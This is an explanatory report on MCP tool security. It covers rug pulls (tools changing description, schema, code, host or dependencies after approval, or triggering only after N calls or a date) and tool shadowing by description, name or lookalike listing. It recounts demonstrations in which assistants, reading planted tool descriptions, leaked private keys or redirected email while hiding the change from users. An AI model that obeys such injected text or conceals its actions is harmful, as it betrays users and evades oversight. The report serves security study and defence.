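# Rug pulls and tool shadowing: AI connectors that change after approval or divert calls meant for trusted ones

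## What does a user approve when connecting a tool to an AI assistant?

Rug pulls and tool shadowing are two attacks on AI assistants that act through tools from outside suppliers. In a rug pull, a tool changes in a harmful way after a user or reviewer has approved it. In tool shadowing, one tool alters or captures calls meant for another. Both names came into use for AI tools with *MCP Security Notification*, a warning published on 1 April 2025 by Invariant Labs, which made security software for AI agents. "Rug pull" was already slang for a cryptocurrency fraud in which promoters collect money for a new coin and disappear with it.

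A language model only produces text, so an assistant needs other programs to send an email or query a database. The model must be given a list of the available programs and the input each one takes. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, provides a common format for this. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), security guidance from the US National Security Agency, describes it as the de facto standard. ChatGPT, Cursor, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and Visual Studio Code have adopted it, according to an Anthropic announcement that TechInformed reported. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol project (2026) counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main developer kits.

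A server is a program that offers tools. Here, "client" means the whole AI application, including the part that connects to servers and passes their tools to the model. The specification calls the whole application the "host" and only the connecting part the "client". In a finished product, the user often sees a server as a connector, listed by name with a switch beside it.

A user might connect two servers to an AI assistant. One comes from their mail provider and offers a tool named `send_email`. The other is a unit converter they found online, from an unfamiliar publisher. Only the mail server seems risky, since a converter has no obvious access to anything.

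### From tool list to tool call

Each server publishes a tool definition for every tool it offers. Its main parts are a name, a description in plain language, and an input schema, which is a machine-readable list of the arguments the tool accepts and their permitted values. A harmless definition for the converter could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "convert_units",
  "description": "Convert a quantity from one unit to another.",
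  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "value": { "type": "number" },
      "from": { "type": "string", "description": "Unit of the value, e.g. mile" },
      "to": { "type": "string", "description": "Unit wanted, e.g. kilometre" }
    },
    "required": ["value", "from", "to"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The last line of the schema makes the tool reject any argument not on the list. Model Context Protocol's *Tools*, the part of the specification that covers definitions, recommends that names have at most 128 characters and no spaces. It has no comparable rule for descriptions, which can contain any prose the publisher writes. Each argument can also have a description.

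Suppose the user asks the assistant to convert 12 miles to kilometres and email the answer to a colleague, Dana. The exchange then runs as follows.

1. The client requests the tool list from each server, and each server returns its definitions.
2. The client merges the lists and places the definitions in the model's context, the body of text from which the model works. They sit there together with the conversation.
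3. The model picks `convert_units` and fills in the arguments: 12, mile, kilometre.
4. The client may show the user the proposed call and wait for permission.
5. The client forwards the call to the converter's server, which runs its code and returns a result, 19.3.
6. The client adds the result to the context. The model now picks `send_email` and fills in Dana's address and a sentence containing the figure, and the client handles this call in the same way.

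Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, point out that this is very different from ordinary software. A programmer who uses a code library specifies in the code which of its functions run and when. With MCP, the model chooses them during the conversation, so any human check on that choice has to come from step 4.

The specification says a person "SHOULD" always be able to refuse a tool call, but it doesn't require this, and it lets client developers choose the mechanism.

 

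Majeed and colleagues found that 37.2% of 1,723 applications on GitHub hold a tool call until someone approves it. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the default settings of 41 popular open-source projects. Seven request approval before ordinary calls, and 32 have no approval step, including 16 of the 25 finished applications and all 16 developer kits. Yao and colleagues also paired each application with a sample of tools that can delete data, send messages or do other lasting damage, and found no approval step in 60.7% of the pairs. Well-known commercial products do better, and the figure fell to 47.5% when seven closed-source products, including Claude Desktop and Cursor, were added.

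A server can send the user its own confirmation request through the client, so the mail server could request confirmation before it sends anything. But Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive tools in the official MCP registry have no server-side confirmation.

### Four things behind one "allow"

A user may see an "allow" button when adding a server, when signing in to an account the server will use, and before a single call. Any of these clicks can feel like approval of the whole tool, which includes its definition, the code that runs, the publisher and the address at the other end of the connection. Neither the user nor the client sees all of these in full.

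| Part of the tool | What the user sees | What the client checks |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Usually the name, sometimes the description | Its format |
| Code | The source, if the publisher has released it and the user looks | Nothing about what the code does |
| Publisher's identity | A name or logo, often the publisher's own choice | Nothing, unless the product adds a check of its own |
| Network address (remote servers) | The address, if the user typed it in; otherwise often just the connector's name | That an encrypted connection leads to that address |

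The tool's definition is closest to what people think they are approving, but they may not see even that clearly. When Invariant Labs tested the code editor Cursor in 2025, its confirmation dialog showed a short tool name and hid part of the arguments, even in the expanded view. A fuller dialog would be only a partial fix, because the tool's publisher wrote the text in it. *ETDI* (2025), a proposal for signed tool definitions, objects to approval prompts in general because users must rely on a description that may be false.

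Definitions can also carry labels such as "read-only" or "destructive". The Model Context Protocol project (2026) describes all these labels as hints that clients must treat as untrusted unless they trust the server. Some clients still act on them. According to Yao and colleagues, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, skips its prompt for a tool labelled read-only and not destructive. An unknown publisher's own label can therefore determine whether the user gets a prompt.

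Nothing in the protocol ensures that a tool's definition matches what its code does. The converter could return correct answers while keeping a copy of everything it receives, and its definition would look exactly like the one above. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) presents a tool that compares input schemas between versions, and acknowledges that this method cannot detect a server that changes its behaviour but keeps the same schema.

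A server's identity is easy to confuse with its address. Metere (2026), who works for a company that ships an admission check for servers, distinguishes the two in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*. TLS, the encryption used on the web, shows that the client has reached the intended address, but an attacker can own an address and hold a valid certificate for it. OAuth, the usual sign-in system, determines what the user may do on the server. Neither establishes whether the server belongs among the assistant's tools. A server's self-reported name does little to settle the question either, since the specification warns that two servers may report the same one.

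In the typical client, according to Metere, approving a server admits every tool on its list, including tools added later. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, similarly explains that approval determines whether a server may load, but not which account it acts under, which of its tools the model may call, or whether a call had the intended effect.

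### A copy on the user's machine, or a service on someone else's

How reliable an approval remains over time depends on where the code runs. A local server is a program on the user's computer that the client starts and communicates with directly. Publishers usually distribute these servers as software packages with numbered versions. A user who installs a particular version of the converter keeps that code until someone replaces it.

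Old versions remain usable for a long time. Ameur and colleagues sampled 657 releases of public server packages from January 2025 to September 2026, installed each with supporting software from the time of its release, and got a tool list from 604 of them. Anyone can compare the tool lists of different releases this way to see what changed.

A remote server runs on its operator's machines and typically serves many clients over the network. The operator can replace the code for all of them at any time without changing the server's address or certificate. Users have no copy of the code, so they can't keep the current version or go back to an older one.

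The NSA advises organisations to run servers locally where they can. But a local program can often read the user's files unless something confines it, and freezing it at one version blocks security fixes along with unwanted changes. Freezing the program also doesn't prevent changes to a service it relies on. A local mail server still has to send its messages through a mail provider, and a local converter could fetch its exchange rates, or its instructions, from a website that the publisher controls.

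### Why a description can act as an instruction

A tool's description is meant to influence the model. "Use this tool for currency as well as length" is a legitimate sentence in a definition, and a model that ignored it would use the tool badly. But the model receives the publisher's text in the same context as the user's request and cannot reliably tell how much authority each should carry. Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, traces this weakness to language models in general, which tend to trust any convincing text they receive. Prompt injection attacks exploit it by planting instructions in material the model reads.

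Tool poisoning is prompt injection through a tool definition. Invariant Labs demonstrated it with a tool that added two numbers. The tool's description included instructions for the assistant to first read the user's private login key and a file of server settings, then pass their contents in an extra text argument. Cursor's agent did so, while the user saw a request to run an addition tool.

In that demonstration the assistant called the malicious tool, so a suspicious user could have refused the call. *Jumping the line*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes an attack that doesn't need such a call. The firm wrote a tool description claiming that every command on the user's system needed a certain prefix. The prefix let anyone on the machine read and change the user's home folder. The clients and models the firm tried, including Claude Desktop, added the prefix to commands they ran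 through other tools. Trail of Bits named the technique "line jumping" because the description takes effect once the client has listed the tools and passed them to the model, before any prompt to approve a call. Both demonstrations used particular products, and neither firm reported how often the attack failed.

Some newer clients save space by loading tool definitions into the model's context only when a search finds them. Claude can do this, and GitHub's Copilot CLI has a similar feature. Anthropic's *Tool search tool* puts the definitions from a typical set of five work-related servers at about 55,000 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. With delayed loading, a poisoned definition has to match a search before it can have any effect. This is a weak barrier, because the publisher writes the names and descriptions being searched. Someone with two small servers may not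 have even that barrier, because the Model Context Protocol project considers it fine to load a handful of definitions at the start.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) states that a server should receive only the information it needs and should not be able to "see into" other servers. The converter's server never receives Dana's address or the text of the email. But the client gathers all the definitions into one context, and the same model that reads the converter's description also fills in the arguments for `send_email`. Invariant Labs redirected email this way in a test with a trusted mail tool and a bogus calculator. Even if a user refuses every call to the converter, its description is still in the model's context when the next email goes out.

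## How can a tool change after it has been approved?

Suppose the unit converter was harmless on the day the user connected it. Its description covered only units, its schema accepted three arguments, and its code did arithmetic. The user approved that version, but next week the assistant will use whatever the server offers then. By that time the publisher, or someone else, may have changed the converter's description, its input schema, its code, the address its registry name points to, or other software it relies on.

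### The description

The simplest rug pull is an edit to a tool's description. For example, the converter's publisher adds an instruction to the description of `convert_units` for the assistant to copy an extra recipient on every outgoing email. If the server is remote, each client receives the new text the next time it requests the tool list. A local server usually needs a new release first, unless it already downloads its description from a website. Either way, the new text reaches the model without any action by the user.

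Anyone who takes over the publisher's account can make the same edit. *MCP-38*, a catalogue of threats to MCP systems (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), gives the example of a calculator tool that passes its first review. Six months later, an attacker gains control of the maintainer's account and adds instructions to the tool's description for extracting cloud credentials.

A client receives both versions of the text, so it could see the full change if it kept the first. But *ChainWatch* (2026) notes that MCP gives clients no built-in way to detect that a definition has changed since approval. A client that compares the texts must still decide whether a difference is malicious, since publishers also reword descriptions to fix mistakes. *MCPShield* (2026) proposes a monitor that uses a language model to look for suspicious changes in servers, and it instructs the model not to treat change alone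 as malicious.

### The input schema

Suppose the converter's next version accepts one more argument:

```json
"context": {
  "type": "string",
  "description": "Optional. Surrounding text, used to tell apart units with the same name"
}
```

The argument has a legitimate use, since an ounce can measure weight or volume. But the model could also put a paragraph from the email to Dana in it, and the converter's operator would then receive that text. The old schema rejected any argument other than the three it listed.

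Developers would call this change backward compatible, because every call that worked before still works. Ameur and colleagues point out that a compatible change can still give a tool more power. If [S] is the set of calls that the old schema accepts and [S′] is the set that the new one accepts, the update is compatible when [S] ⊆ [S′]. It adds no authority when π_K[S′] ⊆ π_K[S], where π_K picks out the values of the arguments that carry authority. This second condition means that the new schema accepts no combination of those values that the old one would have rejected.

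In their definition, an argument carries authority if its value can change what the tool acts on, where data goes, whose account the tool uses, or how the action runs. Free text and limits on the number of search results don't count, although the `context` argument could carry private text to the converter's operator. Their method therefore treats every argument as carrying authority unless the client has marked it otherwise.

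A publisher can also widen a schema in two steps. The first release removes the line that rejects unlisted arguments. A later release lists `context` as an argument, which appears to add nothing because the schema already accepted it.

Ordinary updates can also change a tool after it has been approved. Desktop Commander is a server that lets an assistant run commands and work with files. In version 0.1.34, according to Ameur and colleagues, its `execute_command` tool took a command and a time limit and rejected any other argument. Version 0.1.35 added `shell`, which selects the program that interprets the command and accepts any string. The release notes, Desktop Commander's *DesktopCommanderMCP v0.1.35*, present this as a convenience, for example for Windows users who switch between PowerShell and Command Prompt. But a rule written to permit or block commands in one shell may not work in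 another, where the same text can have a different effect.

The release also improved security by blocking potentially dangerous commands by default and improving the checks on file paths. It replaced several tools for allowing and blocking commands and folders with a single configuration system, which the assistant can also change through a tool call. The notes advise users to change these settings in a separate chat from their main work. A reviewer would have to weigh all these changes, of which the new `shell` argument is only one.

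Other updates that Ameur and colleagues verified by hand added a `webhookUrl` parameter (an address that can receive data) to Firecrawl's server and a `target_project_id` parameter to GitLab's. Anyone who can change a tool's description can usually add parameters too. The client can see the new parameters because the tool list contains the whole schema, but none of the eight products that Ameur and colleagues surveyed was known to ask for approval again after such an addition.

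### The code behind the same definition

The publisher can also change the code without changing the definition, so that the converter starts copying every request or returning slightly wrong figures. Comparing tool lists does not reveal this. As with the description, the change is easiest to make on a remote server, because a local one usually needs a new release.

In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, Kim and Kang (2026) sent the same calls to pairs of real releases. In the reference server for Git, a system for tracking changes to code, the relevant tool definition was identical in releases 2025.11.25 and 2025.12.18. The older release treated one argument as an option for the Git program and created a test file, while the newer one rejected the call in all three paired runs. They found the same pattern in DBHub, a database server. Version 0.22.2 changed a database even in read-only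 mode, and version 0.22.6 refused the same call in all five runs.

Both of these hidden changes were improvements. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the Git server passed arguments to Git commands without checking them before version 2025.12.17. An attacker who could influence those arguments through prompt injection could run commands on the user's machine. If a client could reject all changes in behaviour, it would have rejected this fix too.

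A tool's result can also change without new code. In another of Kim and Kang's tests, a local model requested the task list from an empty OpenClaw session. After a reconnection, the tool definitions and arguments were identical, but the repeated request went to a different session and returned a task stored there.

If a converter runs locally, a client or the operating system could record which files the converter opens, which programs it starts and which network addresses it contacts. MCPShield uses signals of this kind. A client receives only the responses from a remote converter, so it might detect a wrong conversion but cannot detect that the operator has kept a copy of the request.

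### The address behind a registry name

The official MCP registry stores a record of the converter, not its code. According to the Model Context Protocol project, the record contains the server's name, how to run it, and either the package to install or the remote address to contact. Model Context Protocol's *registry aggregators* explains that published records generally can't be changed, apart from a status field. A publisher who moves the converter to another host would therefore normally publish a new version record under the same name.

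A client that looks up the latest record will follow the converter to its new host. A client that saved the old address at installation will keep using it until it checks the registry again. Either client could compare the old and new hosts, but the protocol doesn't notify installed clients of the move. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, found 370 servers that had changed host under an unchanged registry name, and considers most of these moves routine. The registry record doesn't show whether the original publisher moved the server or an attacker took over the name.

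The guidance for Model Context Protocol's *remote servers* is that software reading the registry should identify records by name and version, not by address, because several names can share one address. Clients therefore recognise a server by its name, even though the host behind that name can change. Kraishan also found no tool definitions in any of the registry's 72,606 version records, since the format has no place for them, so a client can't use the registry to check whether the new host offers the tools that the user approved.

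A connector's owner can change even if its address doesn't. Shen and colleagues describe an attacker who buys a publisher's expired domain name and runs a different server there. Existing clients then connect to the attacker's server with no change to their settings or the registry record.

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) warns that a server's live tools can change while its registry description stays the same, so an unchanged description is weak evidence of how the tools behave.

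### Packages, dependencies and owners

Most programs include libraries that other people maintain. The converter might use one to fetch exchange rates. If an attacker takes over that library and publishes a new version, the next installation of the converter can bring in the attacker's code, even though the converter's publisher has changed nothing. A new owner of the converter could also publish updates under its old name.

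The original publisher can cause harm too, perhaps without intending an attack. In another example from Shen and colleagues, the maintainer of a popular server adds usage reporting that also sends users' access keys to the maintainer's analytics server.

Updates may arrive without the user choosing them. According to Desktop Commander's release notes, *DesktopCommanderMCP v0.1.37*, people who installed the server with NPX, a program that downloads and runs packages, don't need to do anything to update. Even a user who keeps the converter at one version may get new library code when reinstalling it, if that version accepts a range of library versions.

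A client that installs the package itself could record the version and fingerprint of the package and every library it uses. A client that only starts the server with a saved command may detect only that a program is running and that its tool list looks the same as before.

### Good behaviour until a trigger

A tool can also change its behaviour without an update if the harmful code was there from the beginning. *Evasive Intelligence* (2026) compares this problem with logic bombs, a long-standing worry in computer security. A logic bomb behaves normally under inspection and activates only when a particular condition holds.

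The converter's condition could be a date. Its code would check the computer's clock and return correct answers until the first of next month, so a reviewer who tested it this week would find nothing wrong. Someone reading the source code of a local server might find the date, but there would be no date to find if the program instead waited for a signal from a website its publisher controls.

The change could also depend on how many times the tool has been used. In *TrustShiftProbe*, Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) built test servers that return correct results before call N and altered ones from call N onward. A reviewer who makes 20 calls to a converter with a threshold N of 50 will see only correct results. Trying unusual inputs doesn't help, because the switch depends only on the number of calls. Some of the researchers' tests used a fixed threshold, and others drew it from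 a range.

The altered results can look normal. One method that Rostamzadeh and colleagues tested returns real data about the wrong thing. For example, a converter asked about US dollars could use the correct rate for Australian dollars. Another method changes the figures a little more with each call. Both kinds of result fit the expected format, and the tool's definition never changes.

A server can also change its behaviour depending on who is asking. It may recognise a reviewer's account or network address. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*, clients should also identify themselves on every request under the July 2026 specification, and the published example includes the application's name and version. This has ordinary uses, such as avoiding a feature that an old client can't handle, but a converter could use it to give correct answers to a known scanning program and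 altered ones to a popular assistant. Reviewers can copy the identification of an ordinary client, though this won't help if the converter recognises their account.

### What the July 2026 specification allows

Model Context Protocol (2026) released a major revision of the specification on 28 July 2026. It removed protocol-level sessions, so each request now stands alone and any copy of a server can answer it. The rules for tool lists changed with it. In the specification's language, "MAY" permits something, "SHOULD" recommends it and "MUST" requires it. The tools page from Model Context Protocol leads to these results for the converter:

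| When the converter's tool list changes | Does the specification permit it? |
|---|---|
| Over time, for example after an update | Yes |
| According to the permissions of the account making the request | Yes |
| From one connection to another, with everything else the same | No |
| As a side effect of an earlier request on the same connection | No |

The rule on permissions lets the mail server offer a tool for deleting messages only to users who have granted that permission. A reviewer and a user can therefore properly receive different tools from the same server, so a clean review covers only the tool list that the reviewer's account received.

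Clients can check for banned variation between connections by connecting twice with the same credentials and comparing the tool lists. But the list may change over time, so a single difference doesn't prove a violation. *Exposed by Design* (2026) describes a scanner that requests the list, then requests it again after 30 seconds or after calling a tool. It reports a possible rug pull if a name or schema fingerprint has changed without a notice from the server. The scanner would miss a change made a month later. These rules also cover only the tool list, so they don't stop the converter from returning altered results after its fiftieth call.

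Change notices are optional. A server can declare that it sends them, and it then SHOULD send one when its tool list changes, but only to clients that have opened a special stream and subscribed to this type of notice. The notice doesn't include what changed, so the client must request the list again and compare it with a saved copy to find out. Because the notice comes from the server, a publisher carrying out a rug pull can choose not to send it.

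Notices also have technical problems even with honest servers. *TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026), the proposal behind the new caching rules, explains that many clients and servers struggle to keep the necessary streams open. Simple servers whose tools rarely change still have to support these streams to keep clients up to date.

The specification therefore adds two fields to every complete tool list. The first, `ttlMs`, is the suggested number of milliseconds that the client can reuse the list after receiving it, so a value of 300,000 means five minutes. Once that time has passed, the client should request a new list the next time it needs one. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* calls this value a hint rather than a guarantee, because the server may change its tools before the time runs out. The client may request a new list early, or keep using an old one if it can't reach the server.

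A long `ttlMs` can delay both the arrival and the removal of a poisoned description. McCaffrey considers the risk from a malicious server setting an excessive value to be minimal, because clients can ignore the field. The server's code can still change after a client saves the tool list, so the model may read yesterday's definition of `convert_units` while the server runs today's version.

The second field, `cacheScope`, controls who may reuse a saved list. "Public" allows a shared gateway, such as one that serves a whole company, to give the same list to all its users. "Private" limits reuse to requests with the same authorization. A server that offers different tools to different users should use "private", but the server sets this label itself. If a malicious converter marks a poisoned list as public, a gateway that receives it once could give it to all its users until the list expires.

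None of these rules requires the user to approve a changed tool again. The tools page, the caching page and the summary of changes in the July release contain no such requirement. The tools page recommends that clients ask for confirmation of sensitive operations, but this applies to individual calls, not to changes in the tool between calls. *ETDI*, the proposal for signed definitions, would require approval of each new version, but it isn't part of these rules.

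### A change between the call and its execution

The user may approve a call to one version of a tool and get another, because an ordinary call contains only the tool's name and arguments. It doesn't record which version of the tool's definition the model read.

Kim and Kang showed the effect with GitHub's server. Versions 1.3.0 and 1.4.0 both accept a request to create a repository (a store for code) that gives only a name. If the request omits the `private` argument, version 1.3.0 makes the repository public and version 1.4.0 makes it private. The new default is safer, but a model given the new definition can correctly omit the argument and still create a public repository if the call reaches the old version.

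This can happen during a gradual update, when old and new copies of a server run side by side. Kim and Kang put two copies of each version behind a system that distributed calls between them at random. Whenever a call based on the new definition reached an old copy, it produced a request to create a public repository. They then tested a rollback, in which all copies returned to version 1.3.0 while a call was waiting. Every delayed call produced a request to create a public repository, although the server's address and the tool's name stayed the same. Explicitly setting `private` to true avoided the problem. They recorded the requests without creating any real repositories.

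Microsoft's Azure server changed in a similar way between two test releases. When a call omitted the setting for public network access, version 2.0.0-beta.31 enabled access and beta.32 disabled it. Kim and Kang confirmed the difference with 30 pairs of calls.

A tool can also change while a call waits for the user's approval, so that the call no longer does what the model intended. Kim and Kang tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's Codex software and a tool made for the experiment. The model left out the recipient, which under the tool's definition meant the call would use a safe default. While the call waited for approval, an update changed the default to a protected recipient and the server sent a change notice. The software kept the original arguments, and all 12 delayed calls went to the new recipient. In six control runs with no change or a compatible one, the calls had the intended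 effect. Stricter checks stopped the call in two other runs.

An attacker could create this situation without writing malicious code. Someone who controls how a company runs its GitHub server could take the copies running version 1.4.0 offline while a user decides whether to approve a call. The approved call would then go to version 1.3.0, a genuine release, and create a public repository.

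## How can one tool divert calls meant for another?

A rug pull changes the tool the user approved. In tool shadowing, a different tool interferes with calls meant for the trusted tool, which stays the same. For example, the unit converter could cause an email meant for Dana to go to someone else, even though the mail server's definition, code and address are unchanged.

Researchers use the word "shadowing" for two different attacks. Invariant Labs meant a malicious tool whose description changes how the assistant uses a tool from another server. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MCPGuard*, mainly mean a malicious tool with the same name as a legitimate one, and Shen and colleagues extend this to similar names. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MCPXKIT*, a catalogue of 31 attacks on MCP, keep Invariant's meaning and call the same-name attack "malicious tool coverage". They also complain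 that the field's terms are inconsistent. Two papers that report results for "shadowing" may therefore have tested different attacks. The term "tool poisoning" varies too. *ETDI* uses it for a tool that impersonates a trusted one, while most other authors use it for instructions hidden in a description.

In this report, shadowing by description means that a malicious tool's description changes how the model uses a trusted tool. The trusted tool still receives the call, but with the wrong contents. Shadowing by name means that a malicious tool has the same name as the trusted one, or a similar name, and receives the call instead.

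### Shadowing by description

Invariant Labs connected Cursor to two servers. The trusted one offered a tool for sending email, and the malicious one offered a tool that supposedly added two numbers. Most of the adding tool's description was about email. It gave a technical excuse involving proxies and claimed that all messages now had to go to a particular address, which belonged to the attacker, with the real recipient listed in the body. It also told the model to hide this from the user and warned that the application would crash and lose data if the model put the real recipient in the usual field.

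Cursor's agent complied. It sent emails to the attacker's address even when the user had explicitly named someone else.

The same attack on the email to Dana would run as follows.

1. The client requests the tool lists from the mail server and the converter, and places both sets of definitions in the model's context.
2. The user asks the assistant to email Dana about lunch. No conversion is involved.
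3. The model correctly picks `send_email`. It has read in the converter's description that emails must go to a certain address, so it enters that address as the recipient and puts Dana's in the body.
4. The client forwards the call to the mail server. The call is valid, because the recipient field contains a properly formed address.
5. The mail server sends the message from the user's own account and reports success.

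The converter's description takes effect in step 3, so the attack works even if the assistant never calls the converter. Checking the converter's code doesn't help, since it might do nothing but arithmetic. The mail server can't detect the attack either, because it receives the arguments without the conversation that produced them.

The assistant's activity log would show one successful call to `send_email`, a tool the user trusts. Invariant found that the changed recipient appeared in Cursor's log only in the arguments of the call. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, examined four clients: Cursor, Windsurf, Cline and Claude Desktop. All except Cline hid arguments and results behind a short summary by default, so the user would see only that an email had gone out. The attacker could then forward the message to Dana, whose address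 is in the body, and she might reply as usual.

Li and Gao reproduced the redirected email in other clients. Of the four clients, only Claude Desktop checked the arguments, and it did so inconsistently. Sometimes it blocked the call, but at other times it displayed a refusal and made the call anyway.

Invariant warns that a malicious tool description could also make the model pass one server's credentials to another, or override instructions that a trusted server supplies for its own tools. It could also exploit a bug in a legitimate server. For example, some tools insert an argument directly into a database command, and a malicious description could lead the model to supply an argument that changes what the command does. Li and Gao's scanner found exploitable flaws in 833 servers across four public registries. They checked 41 of these servers by hand and confirmed flaws in 37.

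Wang and colleagues describe a variant in which the malicious tool's description sets a "global rule", such as requiring the assistant to call that tool before any other. The converter would then appear in the log, but it could receive information about everything the user does with the assistant.

Clients can't reject every tool description that mentions another tool, because honest publishers write such descriptions too. Li and Gao also searched tool descriptions for suspicious wording and flagged 18 servers. Most were deliberate demonstrations of attacks, but five contained apparently well-meant instructions to call other tools. One email server's description of its tool for listing messages included an instruction to call `mark_email_as_handled` afterwards to clear a message from the inbox. This is reasonable unless another connected server has a tool with the same name, in which case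 the call may go to the wrong server.

### Shadowing by name

If the converter's publisher adds a tool called `send_email`, the client gives the model a merged list with two tools for sending email. Hou and colleagues used this example in *Model Context Protocol (MCP): Landscape, Security Threats, and Future Research Directions* (2025). If the client calls the publisher's tool, the attacker receives the message and can do anything with it.

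Name collisions also happen by accident. For *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* (2025), Microsoft researchers started and inspected 1,470 servers and found collisions among 775 tools. The most common name was `search`, which 32 servers used, and nine servers used `send_message`.

A Cursor user described such an accident in a forum post, *MCP Tools Name Collision Causing Cross-Service Tool Call Failures*. The user had connected servers for GitHub and for Obsidian, a note-taking program, and both offered a tool named `get_file_contents`. A request meant for Obsidian went to GitHub's tool, which returned an error because it required the owner of a code repository. The error revealed the mix-up, but an attacker could avoid such an error by copying the trusted tool's input schema along with its name.

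What happens in a collision depends on the client:

| How the client handles two tools named `send_email` | Which server receives the call |
|---|---|
| Uses the first one in its list | The server listed earlier |
| Lets the last one replace the others | The server loaded later |
| Offers both to the model | The server whose tool the model picks |
| Adds a different prefix for each server | The server whose prefixed tool the model picks |
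| Follows a priority list | The server that the user or administrator ranked higher |
| Reports an error | Neither, until someone resolves the conflict |

When Li and Gao tested Cursor in 2025, it called whichever tool of the same name came first in its list. Cursor added the server's name to each tool's name so the model could distinguish the two versions of `send_email`, but it ignored these prefixes when it made the call. In one logged test, the model picked the second server's tool and the result came back from the first. Cursor took the order from its configuration file, so a malicious server listed above the mail server could receive calls that the model had correctly addressed to the mail server. The other three clients didn't have this fault. Cursor acknowledged the report and classified it as a functional issue.

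*ETDI* describes a related risk in clients that remove duplicate tools. If a malicious tool copies a trusted tool's entire definition, the client may treat the two as one and keep whichever it discovered first.

A prefix solves the routing problem if the client routes calls by it. Claude Code adds one, according to Microsoft. The documentation for Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, gives the format as `mcp_{serverName}_{toolName}`. The mail tool might become `mcp_mail_send_email`, and the converter's impostor might become `mcp_converter_send_email`. The model then has two different names to choose from, and the client can match each to its server. Gemini CLI takes the server name from the user's settings, which the publisher normally doesn't control.

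Tool names can still collide in some cases. If two servers have the same name in the settings and offer tools with the same name, the later tool replaces the earlier one in Gemini CLI. The underscore that separates the server name from the tool name can also appear within either name, so a server called `mail` with a tool called `work_send` gets the same full name as a server called `mail_work` with a tool called `send`. This would rarely happen by chance, and an attacker would need to know or guess what the user had called each server.

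The July 2026 Model Context Protocol specification leaves name collisions largely to clients. It recommends but does not require that tool names be unique within a server, and two servers may use the same name. It likewise recommends that clients combining several servers distinguish their tools, for instance by adding a prefix, and that they not rely on the name a server reports for itself. If a client built its prefixes from self-reported names, the converter could call itself by the mail server's name and the collision would return. Microsoft had argued in 2025 that the protocol itself should provide formal namespaces, which would separate the tools of different servers in every client.

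The rule about unique names doesn't cover a tool's optional title and icon, which a client may display to the user. Even if a prefix sends each call to the right server, two tools with the same title and icon could look identical on screen. Tool names are also case-sensitive under the specification, so a check for exact duplicates would miss `send_email` and `Send_Email`. *MCPSecBench* (2025), a set of security tests for MCP, found that three clients failed to distinguish a legitimate tool from an impostor with a nearly identical name.

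Companies sometimes connect their assistants to a gateway, which combines many servers and presents them as one. Stacklok's *Tool aggregation and conflict resolution*, the documentation for one such product, describes three ways to handle tools with the same name. By default, the gateway adds prefixes to the names. An administrator can instead rank the servers, and the gateway keeps the tool from the highest-ranked one. The third option is to name every conflicting tool by hand, and the gateway won't start until the names are complete.

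As a safeguard under the ranking option, if one of the conflicting tools comes from a server that isn't in the ranking, the gateway drops all the tools with that name, including the ranked server's. Stacklok explains that an access rule may refer to a tool only by name. If a company permits its staff to use `create_issue`, and the tool with that name silently changes from one server's to another's, the permission would then apply to a tool that the administrator never considered.

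Removing a server can also cause mistakes. Li and Gao found that all four clients kept the removed server's tool names in saved conversations. When the user continued such a conversation, the model could request a tool that no longer existed, and the client would try to call it without checking. After the call failed, the model might pick an unsuitable tool. If the user had disconnected the mail server but kept the converter, the closest remaining match might be an impostor on the converter's server.

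### Competing to be chosen

A malicious tool can also attract calls by advertising itself, which several researchers call preference manipulation. Hou and colleagues found in experiments that a client was more likely to choose a tool whose description included a request for priority, even when the tool was worse or potentially harmful. Guo and colleagues give the example of a tool called `email_sender_v2` that claims the original `email_sender` is no longer available. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a classification of MCP attacks and defences, lists other methods, including false "premium" claims and exaggerated claims about how up to date a tool is.

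Server prefixes on tool names don't prevent diversion. They show that `mcp_mail_send_email` and `mcp_converter_send_email_v2` belong to different servers, but the model can still choose the second because its publisher wrote in the description that the first is out of date. The model usually can't check this claim independently. It has only the two publishers' descriptions, and an honest mail provider is unlikely to have mentioned that its tool still works.

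The line between diverting calls and ordinary promotion is unclear. A publisher may truthfully describe a tool as faster than its rivals or recommend it for a particular task, and the model can't choose well without such information. Diversion can also have a commercial motive. Guo and colleagues cite research on manipulating an assistant's choice of tools for economic gain, and a publisher that charges for each call would profit from extra calls without stealing anything.

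This kind of diversion is easier to notice than shadowing by description, because the log shows the name of the tool that received the call. A user who reads the log carefully may wonder why a unit converter is sending email. But the name might mean little to someone with dozens of connected tools, and `email_sender_v2` looks like a routine update.

### Lookalike listings

An attacker can also divert calls before the assistant is involved, by getting the user to install the wrong server. Shen and colleagues give the example of two listings called `google-drive-connector` and `google_drive_connector`. A person may not notice that one uses hyphens and the other underscores, and an automated installer could pick the wrong one. Once the fake is installed, the client has only one set of Google Drive tools, so it has no collision to detect.

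Voice assistants had a similar problem. In 2018, researchers used the term "skill squatting" for publishing an Amazon Alexa add-on with a name that sounded like an existing add-on's. If Alexa misheard a request for the existing add-on, it opened the attacker's instead.

MCP package names are easy to confuse because they have no standard form. Developers often add `mcp` or `mcp-server` to the name of the service their server connects to. If the mail provider publishes its server as `examplemail-mcp`, an attacker can publish `examplemail-mcp-server`, which looks just as official. Li and Gao call this affix-squatting, and unlike most lookalike web addresses, it doesn't depend on a spelling mistake.

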